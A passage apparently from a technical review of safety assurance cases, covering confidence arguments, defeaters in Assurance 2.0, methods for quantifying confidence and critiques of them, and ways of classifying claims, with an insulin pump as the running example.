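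If the manufacturer bought a different sensor with an accuracy of 4 per cent, engineers would need new arguments for the sensor and for the connection. The controller's module would not change, because its assumption would still hold. Sensor specialists could also write their module without understanding the rest of the pump. McGeorge and Glomsrud refer to established methods, such as hazard analysis, instead of including their details in the argument.

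The gain is clearest when a strategy needs only a sentence or two of justification. A GSN justification, which has no evidence beneath it, is enough for "every infusion is either commanded or uncommanded", but not for "these tests are thorough enough to show that the dose calculation is correct", which needs facts about the testers, the test cases and the software version. An author who supplies those facts has written most of a confidence argument, even if it isn't labelled as one. McGeorge and Glomsrud demonstrate their approach on an abstract system with three components and do not compare it with a case that has a separate confidence argument.

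### Doubts as defeaters

Assurance 2.0, which recommends deductive steps wherever possible, also puts the reasons for believing a step into the main argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that every inductive step contains an unidentified doubt, because otherwise it would be deductive. They want whoever writes the argument to remove the doubt or identify it.

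An author makes the step deductive by adding an extra premise, called a side-claim. For the step from five hazards to a safe pump, the side-claim would be that the team has identified all the hazards and that the argument deals with them individually and in combination. The author has to support it like any other premise, perhaps with evidence that a competent team used an accepted method of hazard analysis. Hawkins and colleagues would put that evidence in the confidence argument.

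Bloomfield and Rushby limit the resulting clutter by allowing only five types of step and by keeping technical theories in separate documents. They also ask people writing a case to divide the use of evidence into two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about what was measured, such as "the tests exercised every decision in the code". That claim then supports a useful one, such as "the code contains no unintended functions", which a reviewer can dispute while accepting the measurement.

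#### Recording a doubt

The author records a doubt about part of the case as a defeater, a claim that challenges a particular claim, step or piece of evidence. A reviewer might attach "The hazard list omits burns from the battery" to the pump argument. The software tool for Assurance 2.0 then treats the claim that the pump is adequately safe as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater.

The developers can respond in three ways:

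- They can refute the defeater, for example with measurements showing that the battery never gets hot enough to burn skin.
- They can accept it and change the argument or the pump, by adding a sixth hazard or insulating the battery.
- They can accept it as a residual doubt, if the risk is small enough.

A refutation may have a defeater of its own. For example, someone could object that the engineers measured only new batteries. The developers can keep the whole exchange in the case so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see how it was answered.

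When a defeater is true or a supporting claim is false, the tool normally marks the conclusion as unsupported rather than false. Suppose an author argues that the pump cannot deliver an overdose because its motor cannot run too fast. If the motor can run too fast, the argument fails, but a valve might still prevent the overdose. The exception is an "exact defeater", which the author labels as the precise negation of the claim it challenges. If an exact defeater is true, the tool marks that claim as false.

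#### Deciding when to stop

The case is finished when it is indefeasible, meaning that its developers have considered every reasonable doubt and are confident that no credible new information would change the decision to use the system. Some known doubts may remain. For example, a spacecraft designed to survive two faults might encounter three, but the developers may decide that this is unlikely enough to accept.

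Bloomfield and Rushby divide such doubts by the risk they pose. A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the developers have to eliminate or reduce it. A minor doubt is tolerable alone, but many of them together may not be. For example, people may make mistakes when they check a code analysis tool's warnings by hand, and ten such warnings might be acceptable where a hundred would not. Negligible doubts remain harmless even in large numbers.

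Assurance 2.0 records each doubt precisely for reviewers, but it does not end the regress of arguments about arguments. Developers can list every doubt they have thought of and still miss an important one. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, and would judge a search for defeaters by its method and diligence instead of by how many it found. Otherwise, a team could improve its score by recording and refuting trivial doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend that evaluators finish by writing down how they understood the case, what they thought of it and what they decided. They sometimes call this statement a "metacase", or a case about the case.

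### What the GSN standard provides

GSN users can choose either approach or combine them. The current version of the standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), has one optional extension for confidence arguments and another for challenges.

In the standard, an assurance claim point is a solid square with a unique label. In 2011 Hawkins and colleagues placed these points only on arrows. The standard also allows them on elements that refer to a document or other item, so a diagram can separate the item's trustworthiness from its appropriateness. The point for possible corruption of the pump's design document by the word processor is on the document's element. The point for patient tampering is on the arrow, because it concerns whether the document suits the pump in use. Where a strategy connects a goal to several lower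 goals, one point covers the whole inference.

The argument behind a mark may be a separate diagram, a goal in the same diagram or a paragraph of accompanying text. A confidence argument written as text can look much like the justifications that McGeorge and Glomsrud prefer.

The standard uses a dashed arrow to link a claim or piece of evidence to whatever it challenges, and a cross to mark anything a challenge has defeated. Challenges can also be challenged. Defeaters that remain in a finished case may represent doubts the developers have accepted. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that it has not clearly explained how the new extensions work together, and plans to do so in the next version.

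The standard and Assurance 2.0 differ in how defeating one piece of support affects the conclusion. Suppose an author supports a claim with a product argument, a process argument and field evidence, and a challenge defeats the field evidence. Under the standard, experts decide how this affects the claim, and they may judge that it is still valid but has weaker support. In Assurance 2.0, a step needs all its supporting claims, so the conclusion would be unsupported until the author repaired the argument.

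## Putting numbers on confidence in an argument

Hawkins and colleagues judge assurance deficits in words, which are hard to use when an engineer has to combine the risk from one system with the other risks in a plant. Doubt about a safety claim contributes to the total risk, because if the claim is false, the system may fail far more often than expected. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculate how much risk a given doubt can add.

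### The cost of a doubt

Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that an emergency shut-off has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.0001. Write *y* for the claimed limit, 0.0001, and *x* for the doubt, 0.01. The assessor has said nothing more, so the calculation must allow for the worst beliefs that fit this statement:

1. With probability 1 − *x* the claim is true. At worst, the pfd is then practically equal to *y*.
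2. With probability *x* the claim is false. At worst, the pfd is then 1, and the system is certain to fail.

Adding the two cases gives

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For the shut-off this is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 0.0101. The assessor claimed less than one failure in 10,000 demands, but the statement guarantees only about one in 100. Nearly all of the 0.0101 comes from the doubt, so claiming a lower probability of failure with the same confidence would hardly reduce it.

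The bound also works in reverse. In real safety cases, Bloomfield and colleagues have seen engineers who need a pfd of 0.001 argue with high confidence for 0.0001, then treat the weaker figure as practically certain. To justify this, *x* must satisfy

*x* + 0.0001 − 0.0001*x* ≤ 0.001,

so *x* can be no more than about 0.0009. The engineers need 99.91 per cent confidence in the stronger claim. If the plant required a pfd of 0.00001, they would need more than 99.999 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them.

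#### How pessimistic the bound is

Belief that the system may be perfect, as in the two-channel argument for reactor protection, lowers the bound surprisingly little. If the assessor gives perfection a probability *p*₀, the bound becomes *x* + *y* − (*x* + *p*₀)*y*. Even with *p*₀ at 0.9, the bound for the shut-off falls only from 0.0101 to 0.0100, because the 1 per cent doubt remains.

A limit on how wrong the claim could be helps much more. If the assessor could rule out any pfd more than 100 times the claimed one, the second case would contribute 0.01 × 0.01 instead of 0.01 × 1, and the total would be about 0.0002. Bloomfield and colleagues consider such a limit harder to defend. Tests can partly support it, since a system with a very high pfd would soon fail.

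An experiment with 12 experts gives some idea of how far the worst case is from what people believe. Bloomfield and colleagues asked them to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it met SIL 2 or better, which means a pfd below 0.01. The worst-case bound for that statement is 0.109, about 11 times the average pfd of about 0.01 implied by the experts' full range of beliefs.

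Even so, an average of 0.01 is on the boundary with SIL 1. The experts thought a high failure rate unlikely, but the possibility raised the average considerably. This supports some assessors' habit of crediting a system with one level less than the evidence suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues think that a claim based mainly on process compliance might need to drop by at least two levels.

### Two legs for one claim

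A developer can also reduce the doubt by supporting the claim with a second, different argument. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model a claim that a system's pfd is below 0.001. One argument, or leg, is a successful verification of the system against its specification. The other is a run of 4,602 tests in which the oracle, the means of judging outputs, reports no failures. With a perfect oracle and no prior reason to favour any pfd, these tests alone would give 99 per cent confidence in the claim.

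The specification or the oracle could be wrong, and both could be wrong for the same reason if the engineers misunderstood the task. Littlewood and Wright represent these possibilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a table of probabilities, and arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. They assume pessimistically that any system verified against a wrong specification passes, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

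The table shows how much doubt remains about the claim for three sets of prior beliefs. The last row is calculated from their formula.

| Prior beliefs | Verification only | Testing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and oracle each 80% likely to be right, and tend to be wrong together | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Specification 65% and oracle 50% likely to be right, and tend not to be wrong together | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
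| As in the second row, but tend to be wrong together | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Littlewood and Wright use the second row to show that a second leg can remove almost two thirds of the doubt. They describe the association between the specification and the oracle as positive, but their printed probabilities make it negative. An expert with those beliefs thinks the oracle is 71 per cent likely to be right when the specification is wrong, and only 38 per cent likely when the specification is right. That would be an odd view of a project where the same people's understanding shaped both the specification and the oracle. With a positive association of the same size, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

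Multiplying the doubts from the two legs also gives the wrong result. In the first row it would give about 0.009, a seventh of the correct figure.

#### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases where favourable evidence makes the claim less credible. In one, an expert begins 99.6 per cent confident that the pfd is below 0.001. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8 per cent.

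This happens because the expert in this example was nearly sure beforehand that the pfd was around 0.0004, which satisfies the claim but should produce about seven failures in that many tests. When none appears, a faulty oracle becomes a plausible explanation, and the expert's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent. The expert also thinks that a bad oracle tends to accompany a bad specification, and that a bad specification tends to accompany a worse system, so confidence in the system falls too.

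In a second example, which involves both legs, the expert's initial confidence is 80 per cent. A successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 successful tests alone would raise it to 99.96 per cent. Both together would raise it to only 96.7 per cent, so an expert who already had the test results would lose confidence on hearing that the verification had succeeded. A successful verification suggests that the specification is wrong, because this expert gave the system less than a 1 per cent chance of passing verification against a correct specification, whereas the model assumes that it would certainly pass against a wrong one.

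The calculations are valid, but the beliefs are unusual, and Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts hold similar ones. They found no case where successful tests lowered confidence after a successful verification. In their model, successful tests can never lower confidence that a system is perfect, because a perfect system always passes and some imperfect ones fail.

The examples still matter to anyone writing a confidence argument, because a clean test report is stronger evidence if the writer can show that the oracle would have caught a failure, for instance by testing the oracle on a program with known faults. Littlewood and Wright found these effects by deriving a general formula. They warn that someone who put a single set of numbers into a network could accept the output without noticing the effects.

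### Carrying confidence up the argument

A full safety case has many steps, so measuring confidence in it requires a rule for combining the confidence values of the individual steps. Many proposals use a Bayesian network with the same structure as the argument. Its nodes are the evidence and claims, and the assessor states how probable each claim is for every combination of true and false supporting claims.

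The top claim of the insulin pump argument has five supporting claims, which can be true or false in 32 combinations. An assessor would have to estimate how likely the pump is to be adequately safe in each case, such as when the claim about electric shock is false and the other four are true. Some methods avoid these estimates by using a simpler rule. Denney, Pai and Habli, for example, calculate confidence in a claim as a weighted average of confidence in its support.

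Methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory separate disbelief from ignorance. A related system, Subjective Logic, expresses an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give formulas for calculating them from *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it. With the usual settings,

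belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

With no observations, the opinion is entirely uncertain. With 50 in favour and 50 against, belief and disbelief are each 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. A single probability of 0.5 could describe either case, but an assessor would ask for evidence in the first case and ask what was wrong with the system in the second.

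Baconian probability expresses confidence as the number of known reasons for doubt, or defeaters, that the developers have eliminated, such as "3 of 4". It needs no estimates of likelihood. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon points out that the count can be high while the claim is probably false, if nobody has thought of an important doubt. A team that has eliminated all four known doubts and then discovers a fifth also drops from 4 of 4 to 4 of 5, although it now understands the system better. Graydon compared five ways of expressing confidence, including integrity levels and Bayesian networks, and found none ideal for every purpose.

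### One pump, several answers

Even simple rules can give different results for the same argument. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe two rules they used in earlier work. One multiplies the confidence in each supporting claim, assuming the claims are independent. The other subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, with a minimum of zero. The second rule gives a lower bound on confidence however the claims depend on one another, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

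The table shows the results of applying both rules, and an equally weighted average, to the pump's five hazard claims. The calculations assume that the pump is adequately safe if and only if all five claims are true.

| Confidence in the hazard claims | Product | Sum of doubts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% in each | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% in each | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 100% in four, 0% in the fifth | 0% | 0% | 80% |

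In the second row, the correct figure depends on how the five claims are related, which the five numbers do not show. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59 per cent. If they are always true or false together, perhaps because they all depend on one power supply, it is 90 per cent. If no two can be false at once, it is 50 per cent. An assessor who reports a single figure has made an assumption about dependence, whether or not it appears in the argument.

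In the last row, where the pump is known to deliver excess insulin, the chance that all five claims are true is zero, but the average is still 80 per cent. A reader who saw only the average might think the argument needed a little more evidence.

### Testing the published methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway looked for this kind of failure in 12 published techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used a weighted average.

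For each technique, they first tried to reproduce the inventors' own example. They then changed the argument or its inputs and checked whether the result was still plausible. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that the inventors could not easily blame implausible results on misuse of the technique.

Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the 12 papers. Two of the other three had no worked example that the researchers could replicate. They reproduced the third paper's calculations but considered its example an unsuitable basis for a counterexample, so none of the three passed the test.

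Six techniques could hide missing evidence or counterevidence, as the average does for the pump. The problem can get worse as the argument grows. One argument that Graydon and Holloway use covers 21 identified hazards. If 20 were fully controlled and one was not controlled at all, an equally weighted average would still be 95 per cent.

Three techniques, including two of those six, gave results that depended on how broadly each hazard was defined, which is an arbitrary choice. For the same pump, an author can list infection as one hazard, or list infection at the needle and infection from the reservoir separately. If the assessor gives every entry 90 per cent, the product of those values falls from 59 to 53 per cent when the list grows from five to six. An assessor with consistent beliefs would avoid this by giving the two narrower claims together the same confidence as the original one.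 Assessors who choose from a short scale of standard values may not make that adjustment.

The remaining counterexamples were specific to particular techniques. They affected three, one of which was also sensitive to the scope of hazards.

#### Evidence from the inventors

Most of the papers offered only an example with a plausible result. Two teams collected some data. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to assess steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When students assessed the same step twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of step. The technique's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 points.

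The technique's results therefore agreed with the students' judgments about as well as the students agreed with themselves. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same experiment to set the technique's parameters. The students may also have misjudged the arguments, in which case results that matched their judgments would be wrong too.

Nair and colleagues showed their technique to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway see little value in this result, because the experts had no data on accuracy and may have wanted to please the researchers.

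A technique that misleads in a counterexample may still do better on average than unaided judgement. Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in published safety cases, which suggests that unaided judgement is a modest standard to beat. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique could be better on average, but want evidence from controlled experiments or historical studies.

### Replies to the critique

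#### Counting only the case where every premise is true

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, trace many of the implausible results to two causes. First, Dempster–Shafer rules can behave badly when they combine many beliefs. Second, ordinary Bayesian networks give credit to a conclusion even when some of its premises are false. By the rules of probability,

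P(conclusion) = P(conclusion | all premises true) × P(all premises true) + P(conclusion | some premise false) × P(some premise false).

Assessors can rarely estimate the first factor of the second term, so Nešić and colleagues drop that term and calculate a lower bound from the first term alone. If one of the pump's hazard claims is certainly false, the probability that all the premises are true is zero, and so is the bound. This addresses the counterexamples in which other evidence hides a refuted claim.

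Nešić and colleagues also define what it means for a claim to be true in a context, and require the argument to meet certain conditions before anyone calculates a value. They applied the method to the modified arguments from Graydon and Holloway's study and obtained the values they expected. They contrast this result with all 12 earlier techniques, although Graydon and Holloway had found counterexamples for only nine. The test is useful, but Nešić and colleagues knew the cases when they designed the method, so it is weak evidence of how the method would handle new ones.

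A lower bound can also be too low to help with a decision. Suppose an author treats successful tests and a successful proof as two premises for the same claim, with independent 90 per cent confidence in each. The probability that both premises are true is 81 per cent, so adding the proof as a second leg appears to weaken the argument. Nešić and colleagues regard including premises that a conclusion does not need as an error in reasoning. But developers who add a second leg do so deliberately, in case the first fails.

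#### Logic first, numbers afterwards

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. Both rules give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument, and they largely ignore the argument's shape. In the new method, the formula for a step depends on why the step has several supporting claims. For example, testing and static analysis may remove different concerns about the same program, so confidence in the claim they support can be higher than confidence in either of them. The older rules are still used for steps where they suit the reasoning.

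Bloomfield and Rushby examine Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples and conclude that the new method is not susceptible to them. Part of the reason is that assessors calculate a number only after they have judged the argument logically sound and resolved its defeaters. A known uncontrolled hazard would therefore stop the assessment before a calculation could average out its effect. This does not protect against an assessor who confidently accepts a false claim, because the calculation would pass that confidence on to the claims above it.

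The number also has a smaller role than in many earlier proposals. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby argued that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. They now suggest using the figures to weigh the cost of more evidence against the confidence it would add, and to find the weaker parts of an argument. These uses depend less on the figures' absolute accuracy, although a bad rule could still lead people to focus their effort in the wrong place.

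#### Opinions at every link

The method that Herd and colleagues published in May 2026 assigns a Subjective Logic opinion to each claim and item of evidence in a GSN diagram. Each link has two more opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. In their example, a false premise leads to complete disbelief in the conclusion, so strong evidence elsewhere cannot offset the failure of a claim that the argument depends on.

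The example has seven goals and three items of evidence. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top goal is only 0.86, because each link adds some uncertainty. With more realistic opinions about the evidence, the top goal has belief 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21.

Missing evidence can still be hard to see. Two goals in the example independently support the claim that the first hazard has been mitigated, but one of them has no evidence. When the method combines a completely uncertain opinion with an informed one, it keeps the informed one. Belief in the claim is therefore still 0.91 when there is complete belief in the other evidence. That may be reasonable if the second goal was only a backup. If it was included because the first was not enough, the figure does not show an important gap in the evidence.

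Combining opinions in this way also requires independent sources. Under the formulas, eight favourable observations give a belief of 0.80, and another eight from an independent source raise it to 0.89. If the second source reports the same eight observations, the correct figure is still 0.80. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often violate independence, for example when several measurements use the same data. They did not try the method on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples or with practising assessors. They also report that few practitioners use quantitative methods, mainly because of the extra effort and lack of guidance.

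#### Words instead of decimals

Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, began with interviews about how practitioners assess confidence and what stops them from doing so. The interviews led to Certus, a language in which an assessor can write statements such as "I have very high belief that this claim is true". Each phrase corresponds to a fuzzy set, which represents a vague category by letting values belong to it to different degrees. Whoever writes the safety case also writes the rules that determine how belief in one claim affects belief in the next.

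Certus can represent defeaters, so an assessor can enter counterevidence and specify how it affects belief. This lets authors avoid Graydon and Holloway's first kind of counterexample, provided someone has found the counterevidence and written a suitable rule. Belief can also depend on whether evidence is available and on measurements from the system in operation. For the insulin pump, an author could write a rule that lowers belief in the dose limit if the sensors drift during use.

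Diemert analysed how belief changes as it passes through deep and broad arguments, how sensitive the results are to their inputs, how well the language scales, and what kinds of reasoning it can express. A case study tested its use in a changing safety case. This evaluation goes beyond a single example, but it mainly concerns how the language behaves. To find out whether "very high belief" is justified, researchers would need to collect many such judgements and check how often the claims were true.

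## Claims that are hard to classify, and other classifications

An author has to place a claim in the argument before anyone can say how strongly they believe it. "The pump stops infusing when its flow sensor fails" clearly belongs in a product argument, but "The tests covered every branch of the code" is harder to place. It is about tests, but its truth depends on the pump's code, and authors usually include it to make a test report more believable.

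### Three criteria and five claims

A classification can sort claims by at least three criteria:

- the subject, meaning what the claim is about
- the evidence that supports it
- its role, meaning what it does for another claim

Luo and colleagues use more than one of these criteria. They separate confidence arguments from safety arguments by role, then divide safety arguments by the subject of the top claim. They also expect a product argument to end in product-based evidence. For a claim such as the one about the flow sensor, all three criteria give the same classification. The table applies the criteria to five claims that an author might make about the insulin pump.

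| Claim | Subject | Usual evidence | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers have identified all hazards | The hazard list, compared with the pump | Records of the hazard analysis, accident reports on similar pumps | Justifies the step from the listed hazards to a safe pump |
| The tests covered every branch | The tests, compared with the code | Measurements taken while the tests run | Gives a reason to trust the test results, and may satisfy a standard |
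| The compiler is qualified | A development tool, compared with a standard | Tests of the compiler, or records of its development | Gives a reason to believe that the executable code matches the source code |
| The pump passed the test a standard prescribes | The pump and the standard | A test of the pump | Satisfies a clause, and may support a claim about a hazard |
| The evidence came from a competent team | People | Qualifications and work records | Gives a reason to trust the evidence |

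#### All hazards

The argument that the pump is safe because its listed hazards are controlled depends on the claim that the list is complete. That claim is not about how the pump controls risk, since deleting a hazard from the list would not change how dangerous the pump is.

Hawkins and colleagues treat the claim as an assumption within the safety argument in a simple introductory diagram, but in the pump example they deal with it at an assurance claim point, so its support belongs in the confidence argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would make it a side-claim in the main argument. Under the 2016 taxonomy, it could be the top claim of a process argument about the hazard analysis or of an assurance argument for context.

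*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes an argument pattern that follows the steps of the hazard analysis, on the grounds that a confidence argument has to explain how people produced the evidence. The pattern also covers the measures engineers developed against the hazards they found, and those measures are part of the product. One argument can therefore contain claims about the product and claims about how people produced the evidence, even when its top claim is about a list of hazards.

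#### Branch coverage

A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a decision. Suppose the pump should give a correction dose when the patient's blood sugar reading is 10 or more, but the programmer wrote "more than 10". Tests with readings of 5 and 15 both pass and cover both branches, so the coverage claim is true, but the program still wrongly gives no dose at a reading of exactly 10.

The slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* list "C was tested with full branch coverage" as process evidence, alongside the use of IEC 61508. They describe process arguments as arguments by "delegation" and give them minimal credibility, which is enough for consumers of a system but not for its producers. Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, put an almost identical claim about testing in the main argument, as a step towards the claim that the code contains no unintended functions.

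The slides' criticism of this example is probably too harsh. An assessor who has the code and the tests can measure the coverage again without trusting the developers, but has no similar way to check a claim that reviewers read the requirements carefully. The evidence for the coverage claim is therefore more like evidence for a product claim than the claim's subject suggests.

#### A qualified compiler

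Luo and colleagues classify arguments about development tools as process arguments. However, a compiler is also a product, and its developers could write a product argument for it. The compiler's qualification matters to the pump's developers because analysing the source code is of little use if the compiler translates it wrongly.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Safety Justification Frameworks*, turn this concern into a claim about the system. Their example is a much simplified control system for a nuclear plant, whose software consists of an operating system and an application. They use eight claims to argue that the software carries out its required functions correctly. Seven are about how the two components behave, for example that the operating system correctly transfers values from the input boards to memory. The eighth is that the executable code is consistent with the source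 code, or whichever other form of the software the developers analysed.

A qualified compiler is one reason to believe the eighth claim, but a direct comparison of the source and executable code, like the one seL4's developers automated, is a stronger one. The claim could be true even if the compiler were unqualified. An author who wants to follow the strict rule for product arguments can therefore put the match between the source and executable code in the safety argument and the compiler's qualification in the confidence argument.

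#### A prescribed test

Wassyng and colleagues describe baby walker certification, which relies on stability tests, as focused on the product. Under the 2016 taxonomy, a claim that a walker passed the prescribed test would be the top claim of a compliance argument, because it mentions a standard. Under Gleirscher and Kugele's double labels, it would be both a product claim and a compliance claim. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* distinguishes only process-based and product-based approaches, and treats compliance with standards as process-based. This suits standards for how to develop software, but leaves no clear place for a standard for how stable a product must be.

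If the author removed the reference to the standard and wrote "The walker stays upright when a child leans over the side", the same test result would support a product claim. The original was a compliance claim because a standard required the test.

#### A competent team

A claim that the team is competent seems to be a process claim, judging by both its subject and the evidence for it, but researchers disagree about where it belongs. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) propose a structure for arguing that automated vehicles are safe. They put safety training and safety culture in a process argument, which is part of what they call the risk argument. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which Salem also worked on, puts a similar concern in the confidence argument, namely that engineers with different experience and knowledge of the system will estimate its risks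 differently.

These positions are partly compatible. Doubt about who estimated a risk applies to a particular figure, so a confidence argument can attach to that figure. A company's safety culture affects everything its engineers produce, so it doesn't obviously belong to any single link in the diagram.

Competence plays a different role when the claim is about the system's users. A nurse who sets the pump wrongly can directly cause an overdose, but an incompetent tester can only miss a fault that could cause one.

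### Where process claims belong

Much of this disagreement comes from a conflict between the 2016 taxonomy by Luo and colleagues and the 2011 paper by Hawkins and colleagues, from which the taxonomy took its main division. Luo and colleagues place process and compliance arguments inside the safety argument, whereas Hawkins and colleagues allow only claims about the system there and expect to find process claims in the confidence argument.

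Luo and colleagues adopted the division without its accompanying rule. They come close to the rule when they describe a risk-based safety argument, in which every assertion has a direct role in the claims about hazards. But they describe a process argument as dealing with "the implicit development process assumptions underlying the product-based argument", which is nearly a description of a confidence argument. An argument that competent testers produced the pump's test results therefore fits on both sides of the taxonomy's main division.

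This also affects their survey. They counted 21 process patterns and two confidence patterns, but some of the 21 would probably have counted as confidence patterns if they had sorted every pattern by its role.

The two papers conflict partly because they have different purposes. Hawkins and colleagues tell authors how to write a clear argument, while Luo and colleagues classify existing ones. Some authors give the use of SIL 4 methods as their main reason for believing that a failure rate is low. A catalogue needs a category for such arguments even if nobody should write them. Under the strict rule, these arguments lack the product argument that their process claims were supposed to support.

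#### When a process claim fails

The distinction matters in practice when process evidence is missing. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* describes two situations involving smart instruments, which are measuring devices with built-in software. Its authors, who assess nuclear systems at Adelard, have encountered both.

In one case, the instrument has been on the market for many years. Its makers followed the good practice of 20 years ago, but they have lost or archived the documents, and the engineers may no longer be available. The assessors can still test the instrument, analyse its code and study the faults that users have reported. This product evidence can make up for the missing records.

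In the other case, the makers worked haphazardly and did not keep track of versions, so the assessors cannot be sure which version of the instrument the tests and analyses describe. This doubt about the process may be serious enough to jeopardise the product argument, even if the test results look good. The two cases can look alike at first because much of the same documentation may be missing from both.

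Both instruments lack process evidence, so they fall into the same class when claims are classified by subject, but that evidence has a different role in each case. For the older instrument, the records would have been an additional reason to trust a device that the assessors can examine in other ways. For the other instrument, version control connected the test results to the device. The paper concludes that even a product-based assessment needs some understanding of the development process and confidence in configuration management.

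### Ways to resolve the conflict

One solution is to classify every claim by its role. Bishop and colleagues lean towards this when they write that a case based purely on behaviour would need no claims about process. Process evidence would matter only through its effect on claims about how the product behaves. They similarly treat much of compliance as something that increases confidence in the system and its justification.

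Some compliance claims describe part of how a system controls risk. Standards often require engineers to separate critical systems from less critical ones, or to ensure that no single failure disables a safety function, and a system that meets such a requirement limits the damage a failure can do. Sorting claims by role would put these in the safety argument, while sorting them by whether they mention a standard would hide how they differ from other compliance claims.

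Role is the most useful criterion for a reviewer, who needs to know what else fails if a claim turns out to be false. It is much less useful for a catalogue of patterns, because a claim's role depends on the claims around it. A pattern for arguing branch coverage could support confidence in the tests in one safety case and compliance with DO-178C in another.

A catalogue could instead give each argument several labels, as Gleirscher and Kugele do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* goes further and classifies claims, arguments and evidence separately. For example, a claim may be about what a system can do, while the argument for it compares the system with an existing one and the evidence comes from experts. The paper calls these classifications "orthogonal lenses" and accepts that a safety case will often fall into several categories at once.

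Giving an argument several labels makes it easier to find, but a plain list doesn't show how the labels relate. For example, "process, confidence" could describe one argument that uses facts about testers to support a test report. It could also describe two separate arguments, one about the development process and one about whether a hazard list suits the pump.

The remaining option is to use "process" to describe a claim's subject and "confidence" to describe its role. The table gives an example of each combination of subject and role.

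| | Directly supports a safety claim | Supports trust in another step |
|---|---|---|
| **About the system** | The pump stops infusing when its flow sensor fails | The pump's own checks would probably reveal tampering |
| **About its development** | The team used the methods for SIL 4, so the software rarely fails | The testers were independent of the designers |

The strict rule of Hawkins and colleagues forbids the combination in the lower left, but IEC 61508 permits it by allowing a developer to infer a failure rate from the methods used. The claim in the upper right comes from Hawkins and colleagues' own confidence argument. A confidence argument can therefore contain claims about the system, and some authors use process claims for something other than confidence, so "process" and "confidence" are not interchangeable.

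An author can add compliance to this scheme as a further property, since a claim in any of the four positions might also satisfy a standard. The scheme is the best of the three solutions for describing a complete safety case, because it keeps the information in the 2016 labels and adds what a reviewer needs to know. It takes more work than a single label, and an author can often fill in only the subject for a pattern that isn't part of a safety case.

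### Classifications with other purposes

#### Rules, goals and risks

Bishop and colleagues classify strategies for justifying a system. A rule-based strategy shows that the system complies with accepted standards. A goal-based strategy shows that the system behaves as required. A risk-informed strategy looks for vulnerabilities and shows that unacceptable behaviour is unlikely. The four researchers, three of them from Adelard, presented the scheme in 2012 as part of HARMONICS, a European project to reduce differences between countries in how they justify nuclear software.

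Their simplified control system has to guarantee a condition in the plant, C, such as the pressure staying below a limit. The top claim has two parts: the specification is adequate to guarantee C, and the software implements it correctly. They want all three strategies for the first part.

| Strategy | Possible support for the specification |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | The engineers used suitable methods to write it, and an independent team may have verified it |
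| Goal-based | Verification with a model of the plant shows that a system built to the specification would guarantee C |
| Risk-informed | Such a system would not cause danger by acting wrongly or by failing to act |

Bishop and colleagues point out that the rule-based part would typically not mention C. An author who relied on that part alone could describe an exemplary specification process without discussing the pressure.

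Under the 2016 taxonomy, the goal-based and risk-informed strategies both produce product arguments. The scheme therefore divides the taxonomy's largest group, while putting process and compliance together. It has no separate strategy for confidence, which Bishop and colleagues expect to come partly from trustworthy evidence and partly from repeated review and challenge. They also accept that the strategies overlap, since engineers may use the same information for more than one. The overlap matters little for the scheme's purpose, which is to help an author notice when a major claim has, for example, plenty of rule-based support but no search for vulnerabilities.

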